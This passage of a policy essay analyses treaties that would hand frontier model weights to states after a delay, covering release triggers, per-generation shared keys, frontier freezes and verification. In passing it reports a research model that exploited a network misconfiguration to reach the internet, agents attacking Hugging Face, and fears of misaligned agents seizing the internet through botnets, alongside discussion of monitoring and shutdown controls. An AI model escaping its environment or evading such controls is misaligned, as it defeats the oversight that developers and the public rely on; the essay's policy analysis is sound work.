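|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 months |
| 24 | 28 | 16 months |

There is a commercial reason to expect somewhat fewer open-weight releases. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study a developer that decides how open to make a model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. They find that the better the model is at the start, the more the developer generally prefers to keep it closed, because it can earn enough from subscriptions without the other company's improvements. If they are right, a company that publishes open weights has a reason to stop once it catches up with the frontier. Their analysis is highly simplified, but DeepSeek's new conditions and China's draft export controls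 could also reduce open-weight releases.

A twelve-month promise therefore works like insurance, with the provider as the insurer. The provider gives up almost nothing on the day it signs. But if the open publishers stop releasing weights, it has to hand over models more than a year ahead of anything else the recipient can get, and it may then regret signing.

### A one-year delay applied to OpenAI's models

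The formula compares a model only with other models, so it leaves out how dangerous the model is in itself, which does not fall as *L* grows. OpenAI's own danger ratings can show which hazardous models a fixed delay would release, and when.

OpenAI rates models under its Preparedness Framework. A High rating in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In cyber, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

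| Model | OpenAI's rating | Launched | Weights due after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2026 |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | High in biology and chemistry | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber, also High in biology | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
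| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cyber | 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2027 |

Under a rule in force since 2025, recipients would already have the weights of the first two models. A 24-month delay would make every date a year later but would not remove any model from the list.

The ratings may overstate the danger. OpenAI described the High rating as a precaution in both its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), and said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level. But it launched both models with extra safeguards. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT agent was the first case in which OpenAI's claim of safety depended on its safeguards, rather than just on the model lacking dangerous abilities. Releasing the weights after twelve months would give people the model without that protection.

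How much each release would add depends on *M* for the dangerous skill. GPT-5.3-Codex is the easy case. Its weights should add little to anyone's hacking ability by February 2027, because an open model did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks four months later. Astra is harder to judge. If open models follow with their usual lag, they will match it between January and April 2027, well before its weights would come out in September. But OpenAI describes Astra as a significant increase over GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that far ahead could take a year to match, so its weights might come out at about the same time as the first open equivalent. For ChatGPT agent's biological knowledge, nobody can say whether a release in July 2026 would have been redundant.

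A year's delay would do much more to protect computers from cyberattacks than to protect people from a pathogen. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. OpenAI has sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, so by November 2027 well-maintained machines should be safe from many of these attacks.

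### Three possible triggers

A treaty could tie the release to a date, to the appearance of an equally good public model, or to a test of how dangerous the weights are. Each has a way to fail even if everybody is honest:

| Trigger | What it offers | How someone could game it | How it could fail anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | A date that everyone knows | The provider keeps its best model off the market, so the period never starts | A dangerous model comes out on schedule |
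| Match by a public model | No release ahead of the public level | A developer tunes an open model to the tests | Open releases stop and the trigger never fires |
| Hazard test | A limit on danger, whatever other models exist | The provider chooses tests that are too easy or impossible to pass | A dangerous model never passes, and the state gets nothing |

A **fixed period** is the simplest trigger, but the treaty has to define when the period starts. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of vetted customers, and a provider could argue that such a release is not a public launch. Counting from the first use by anyone outside the company would cover these releases, but a company could still delay the start by using a model only internally.

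Compulsory waiting periods can also make AI systems worse and less safe, according to the preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026). In its mathematical model, two developers race to release first because the leader gets a larger share of the market, and their systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. Suppose a regulator makes them wait between declaring a system finished and releasing it, and allows no changes during the wait. If the wait is not too long, each developer declares its system finished earlier by the length of the wait, so the systems come out on the same date as before but with less work done on them. A minimum standard works better in this model, because the developers have to keep working until their systems meet it.

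This result applies only partly to a treaty. A treaty's delay would begin after the provider had launched its hosted service, so the provider would not lose the market by waiting and would have no reason to rush. Qi's model also assumes that a better model is a safer one, which is wrong for weights that are good at hacking. But freezing the model would still be a problem, because if the provider sealed the weights on launch day, the state would receive them a year later without any of that year's corrections. Qi finds that delays do no such harm if developers may keep improving their models during the wait. The treaty could let the provider replace the sealed copy with a corrected one, as long as an inspector confirms that the replacement is not a weaker model.

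If the trigger is a **match by a public model**, *L* equals *M*, so the gain is always zero. This trigger also removes the insurance, because no public model will ever match the provider's if open releases stop. A treaty that used it would also need a latest release date.

A rule that releases a model's weights once an open model matches it would also need an agreed way to decide that two models match. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its agentic abilities as rivalling those of GPT-5.5, which was less than two months old. Other assessments matched it with GPT-5.4 or the still older GPT-5.2. Under such a rule, the choice of assessment would have determined which OpenAI models had their weights released. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, finds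 that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a rule based on them could release weights much too early. The post cautions that its data are imperfect, and that poor hosting of open models may lower their scores on private tests.

Developers' own claims are even weaker evidence. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The model was not on the test maintainers' leaderboard on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The score also depends on how much information the tester supplies. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, one model, run in the same software each time, succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

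A rival could deliberately produce a matching model by distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved this. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. A government that wanted the provider's weights could sponsor such a project and then announce that the trigger had been met. The release would add little if the copy really were as good, but if it matched the original only on the tests, the government would get a better model than the one it had paid for.

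**Hazard test.** Only this trigger depends on how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test of this kind that the company ran before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, using threat-creation tasks and web browsing for biology, and hacking competitions for cyber. Even then it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High level in biology. This is much better evidence for a permanent release than a refusal rate, such as Astra's 91.5% in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards.

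Tests can become less reliable over time as their material reaches models' training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had reached the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A delay helps because a year after launch, testers can use flaws that nobody knew about when the developer trained the model, so their details cannot have been in its training data.

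The harder question is who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. In August 2026 it applied the same reasoning to Astra and the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. If the treaty let providers withhold any model whose danger they could not rule out, a provider that disliked the treaty could withhold nearly everything. If the treaty required proof of danger, a careless provider could clear a model for release by testing it badly. Vague limits are also a problem. Qi notes that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards under the EU's AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay.

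Experience has not settled where the limit belongs either. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the same level and that little had changed more than a month after its weights were released. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

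A delay can combine a minimum period with a test. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic judged its own progress, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights.

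For weights shared with a state under a treaty, the best of these combinations seems to be a minimum delay of twelve months followed by an outside test for biological and cyber hazards. Twelve months is longer than nearly all the measured lags, and the test addresses hazards that remain after the delay. If a model fails, the provider should have to give the state a substitute by a set date, such as a version trained without the dangerous material or an older model that passes. A state that wants weights for military contests would gain little from this schedule while open releases continue, and I would not expect a provider to offer such a state a shorter delay.

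### A separate key for each generation

Shared keys can carry out such a schedule if every model generation has its own key. In the five-holder example, the provider draws a new secret curve, with new random numbers, for each model. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can then calculate that model's key as *k = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3)*. With small numbers for illustration:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
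| Secret curve | 20 + 5*x* + 2*x*² | 11 + 3*x* + 4*x*² |
| Holder 1's share | 27 | 18 |
| Holder 2's share | 38 | 33 |
| Holder 3's share | 53 | 56 |
| Key they can recover | 81 − 114 + 53 = 20 | 54 − 99 + 56 = 11 |

When the first model is due for release, the three holders combine 27, 38 and 53 and recover its key, 20. They learn nothing about the second key from those numbers, because the provider chose the second curve independently. If the provider had used one key for every generation, the key to the oldest model would have opened all of them.

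If each generation has an independent key, the holders can keep a model sealed because it failed the biology test and still open a safer successor. A provider could instead save effort by calculating each older key from the next newer one, using a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Opening a generation would then open every earlier one, including any the holders had kept sealed, but no later one.

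The holders also need to know that the sealed file contains the right model. Before the provider encrypts it, an inspector can run the weights, compare the answers with those of the hosted service, and record a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. On opening day the state recalculates the fingerprint to check that it matches. Encryption of weights is already in use. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, among Astra's protections. But OpenAI controls that encryption itself, and no developer is known to have shared such keys with outsiders.

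### Who declares the trigger met

Any three key holders could open a model before the agreed date, even a month after its launch, so the treaty has to say who may declare that the delay is over. A fixed period needs hardly any judgement because every holder can check the public launch date. A match or a hazard test needs a panel of testers. AISI and CAISI have the experience, but a state that fears an American cut-off may not accept a panel of only American and British agencies, and would probably want its own experts on it. They could test the unfiltered model inside the provider's data centre, without taking a copy away.

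Neither the provider nor the recipient should decide alone. In the five-holder scheme, a majority of the three neutral states decides whenever the two disagree, so both have to trust those states.

The treaty also needs a default for when the panel cannot agree. If the dispute is about the launch date, the holders should open the model, because the provider could otherwise argue indefinitely. If the dispute is about biological or cyber hazard, the holders should keep the model sealed for now, because opening it cannot be undone, and the provider should deliver the substitute.

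## What happens to the argument if the frontier slows down or stops?

A twelve-month delay protects a provider only if better models appear during those twelve months. If none do, the weights are a year old at release and still the best in existence. The treaties under which states might share weights make this more likely, because they also involve slowing AI development.

### A freeze at month 0

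Suppose a provider deployed model A at month −12, model B at month −6 and model C at month 0, and every developer stops making better models on the day C is deployed. The provider releases each model's weights twelve months after deployment, as promised. As before, a model's value in a contest halves for every six months of progress it is behind the best model.

| Month | Weights handed over | Better models in existence | Value in a contest, compared with the best model |
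|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B and C | 25% |
| 6 | B | C | 50% |
| 12 | C | none | 100% |

By month 12 of a freeze, every recipient holds the best model in existence, and nobody can take it back. From then on, the provider loses the same amount every half-year for as long as the freeze continues, so its total loss no longer has a limit.

The recipients of C gain much more than they would have if the frontier had kept moving, when twelve-month-old weights were usually no better than a model anyone could download for free. If the developers of open-weight models stop too, the best public model stays about four months of progress behind C, or about seven in cyber, and the recipients keep that advantage over everyone who has only public models.

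If governments agreed to a freeze, it would probably be because they thought models like C were already dangerous enough, yet the schedule would still release C's weights. For instance, the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber would still be due for release in November 2027, when defenders would have no stronger model to use against an attacker using it.

A deposit of sealed weights makes this harder to prevent. If the provider gave the key-holders an encrypted copy of C at launch, three of the five can open it at month 12 even if the provider objects.

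### Measuring the delay in progress

A slowdown has the same effect by degrees. Let *s* be the speed of the frontier compared with its earlier pace, so that *s* = 1 is the old pace and *s* = 0 is a freeze. Once the new speed has lasted for the whole release delay *L*, newly released weights trail the frontier by

*gap = s × L*

where the gap is in months of progress at the old pace. With a twelve-month delay, this is the position 24 months after the speed changes:

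| Speed *s* | Progress of the frontier since month 0 | Progress of the newest released weights | Gap | Value in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 1 | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 2 | 48 months | 24 months | 24 months | 6% |

If the frontier slows to a fraction *s* of its current speed, a provider that wants to keep a gap worth twelve months of progress at today's pace needs to delay release by 12/*s* months. That is 24 months at half speed and 48 at quarter speed, and if the frontier stops completely, no delay is long enough.

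### Suspending releases, lengthening the delay or setting a ceiling

A treaty could respond to a freeze in several ways. In the example, they leave the recipients with different models two years later:

| Response at month 0 | Newest weights recipients hold at month 24 | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the schedule | C, since month 12 | The provider keeps it in full and loses its lead |
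| Suspend releases | A | The provider postpones it without a date |
| Lengthen the delay to 24 months | C, just released | The provider keeps it a year late |
| Set a ceiling between B and C | B, since month 6 | The provider keeps it up to a known level |

Suspending releases harms the state less during a freeze than while the frontier is moving. When the provider withheld successors while the frontier was moving, the state's weights fell from 25% to 6% of the newest model's value in a year. During a freeze they stay at 25% because the newest model does not change, so the state loses only the improvement it expected. However, the state gave up its own frontier development in return for a series of models, and that series has now ended with A.

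The provider could also abuse a right to suspend deliveries by declaring that the frontier has stopped during any lull in its own launches. A neutral panel would have to make that finding instead, and it would need to examine developers' internal work, since a company can keep improving its models without launching them.

**Lengthening the delay** suits a slowdown, where the formula gives a definite answer. In a freeze, it only postpones the date when recipients get C. The provider would have to ask for another extension before month 24, and then another, and recipients would reasonably conclude that they would never get the model.

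**A ceiling** sets a level of ability above which the provider releases nothing, however old the model is. Of these responses, only a ceiling lets a state know before it signs which models it will never receive. It also limits absolute hazard, which the other two only postpone. But the parties have to agree where to set it, and further training can raise a released model's ability above it.

On 30 November 2026, both leading American developers proposed ceilings on AI development, though not on releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The thresholds would be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of "model IQ".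 OpenAI has also decided to publish its own progress on this measure. Both steps matter because text prediction had seemed an unlikely basis for a rule.

OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can watch what a model is doing. A model on OpenAI's servers might pass, but nobody can count on monitoring a copy that a foreign state runs in its own building. A treaty would therefore need to set a lower ceiling for releasing models than for developing them.

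DeepSeek's policy has a kind of ceiling that moves with the competition. In a freeze the ceiling would stay in place, because no newer model would move C down from the strictest tier. But a single developer outside the freeze could overtake C and lower its tier, which would not happen under a fixed ceiling.

A fixed ceiling seems the best of these responses to a complete halt, and a longer delay seems the best response to a slowdown. The treaty should include both from the start, because a provider that adds them after the freeze begins is changing the terms once the other side has already made its concessions.

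### What keeps moving during a pause

Most plans for a pause limit the computing that developers may use to train a model, but such a limit does not stop progress. In the formula by Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability rises with computing and with better methods, and at the frontier better methods alone add 0.297 a year. If developers would otherwise have quadrupled the computing in their largest training runs each year, that would have added another 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.233, a year. A cap that held computing constant would leave only the 0.297, so *s* would be about 0.56 and a twelve-month delay would leave a gap of just under seven months.

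This calculation suggests that a cap on computing would roughly halve the speed at which the frontier advances. It is a rough calculation, because the 0.168 is uncertain and developers find some of their better methods by running large experiments that a cap might also prevent.

Holders of released weights can also improve them, as Llama showed, though they have little reason to while newer models keep appearing. In a freeze, the only way to get something better than C is to train C further, so every recipient has a reason to try. If developers agreed not to surpass C and released it to ten governments, the result could be ten slightly different models, all better than C.

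Chips would also keep improving. Better chips add little to the danger of old weights while people can switch to newer, smaller models. But if the freeze covers small models as well, anyone who wants C's abilities has to run C, and each new generation of chips lets more people afford to do so.

If the frontier slows down by agreement, developers outside the agreement matter most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. It calls following closely "drafting", which includes distillation, buying training data months later at a fraction of the price, copying proven methods and stealing secrets. The estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank, which calculated that the leading American companies have about 16 times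 as much computing power as Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, about half of which Chinese developers recover through distillation.

These figures give a range for how long American developers could freeze alone before someone matched them. A Chinese developer that kept up its present pace would reach C's level in about seven months. One that could learn nothing more from American models would return to its own slower pace and take 13 or 14 months. The provider's release of C at month 12 falls between the two. If the Chinese developer published an equal model first, releasing C would add little to anyone's abilities. But the freeze would already have failed, since that developer could carry on past C.

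ChinaTalk's outlook for a slowdown is more hopeful than the one these dates suggest for a stop. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose part of their lead, but probably not all, if their computing or methods are limited. If they instead held new models back for another six months before launch, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

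Releasing C's weights would work against this. American companies now hide their models' detailed reasoning from users, because rivals can train on it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that such defences will hold, but even if they do, anyone with C's weights could read all its reasoning.

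### The slowdowns of 2026

Developers slowed down on purpose several times in 2026. OpenAI did so first in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites its agents' attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cyber. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

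The next stop followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model still in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November. On 30 November OpenAI itself confirmed the pause and said it came "at a real competitive cost".

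In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

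Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing. He gives no values for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency.

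In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend) and to protect its weights better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

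These pauses were too short to disrupt a twelve-month schedule. If every leading developer paused for six weeks in a year, *s* would be about 0.88 and the gap would shrink from 12 months to about 10.6. In fact, the companies paused at different times and kept launching other models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

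The pause Amodei hopes for would have a larger effect. If critical capabilities were otherwise a year away, a one-year delay would halve the speed of the frontier and leave a gap of six months. A two-year delay would cut the speed to a third and the gap to four months, about the same as the usual open-weight lag.

How fast weights age depends partly on the provider's decisions. A provider that pauses training for safety reasons also slows the ageing of the weights it has promised to hand over. Without a clause that adjusts the schedule, the treaty would give a company one more reason to continue a worrying training run.

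Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this reason applies only to a unilateral halt, and that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties. A treaty that shared weights in return for restraint would be an attempt at such a pause, so his answer would matter to any state considering such a treaty.

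The frontier could also appear to stop if companies kept their best models private. Exame, citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said their companies' next models outperformed every released model in mathematics, science and AI research, but were harder to control, and that some might never be released. The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal. If they did, recipients of the weights would hold the best model anyone could buy by month 12, but the provider would still have a better one, and recipients could not tell how much better.

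### If AI speeds up the building of AI

Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that progress had sped up since about the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building its successors. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

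If the whole frontier moved twice as fast, a twelve-month delay would cover 24 months of progress at the old pace, and the released weights would have 6% of the newest model's value in a contest instead of 25%. A four-month open-weight lag would likewise cover eight months of progress at the old pace. Release would be easier for the provider to accept but less useful to the recipients.

The absolute danger would rise, however. Two years after the speed doubled, the newest released weights would be 24 months of progress beyond the best model of month 0, compared with 12 at the old pace. Recipients could fairly ask for a shorter delay to restore the gap they had agreed to. Cutting the delay to six months would restore the gap, but it would also put the newest released weights 36 months of progress beyond that model.

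Defenders get the same twelve months to prepare for a much larger jump in AI capability. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If AI advances that fast, a delay that was once long enough for ordinary software repairs might no longer be.

A fixed ceiling on releases keeps C out of circulation if the frontier freezes, and prevents the scheduled release of increasingly dangerous models if it accelerates. The disadvantage is that, during an acceleration, recipients fall further behind the frontier every month.

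### What a halt would have to say about existing weights

A treaty that halts development must also specify what happens to existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would keep current, safe applications available. Providers could do this by hosting them. Giving each state its own copy of the models would go much further.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* shows why released weights would make a halt harder to check. Its main examples are finding the world's AI chips, confirming that data centres are not conducting large training runs, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. For agreements about how states use AI, inspectors would have to know of every running copy of a model. The paper describes keeping the weights inside a data centre and watching it closely as a promising approach. Inspectors can no longer use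 that approach for a model once a state has a copy it can duplicate.

This matters because a model that programs well can help to design its successor. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones, except for safety work, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A provider can enforce such a rule on its own servers. OpenAI has built a system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls would not work on a state's own copy of C, which the state could use to help design a forbidden model in a building that inspectors did not know about.

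The same paper offers a partial remedy. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with the outside world. Answers to users are short texts that would pass through easily, but the group could not efficiently join a training run spread over many sites. A recipient could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on such a group with plenty of memory to spare.

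It could also train the model further. Running at full speed for a year, 128 H100 chips would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Real training runs use chips less efficiently than that, but improving an existing model usually takes far less computing than building one. So a halt with shared weights would need rules on further training as well as on new models, and inspectors who could check what the chips were doing.

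The treaty should also say what happens to the release schedule when the halt ends. Suppose it suspends releases by not counting the months of the halt towards each sealed model's delay. If development resumes after three years, C comes out twelve months later, when it trails the frontier by roughly the year of progress that the parties first agreed on. If the months of the halt did count, C would be due during the halt, when it would still be the best model anyone had.
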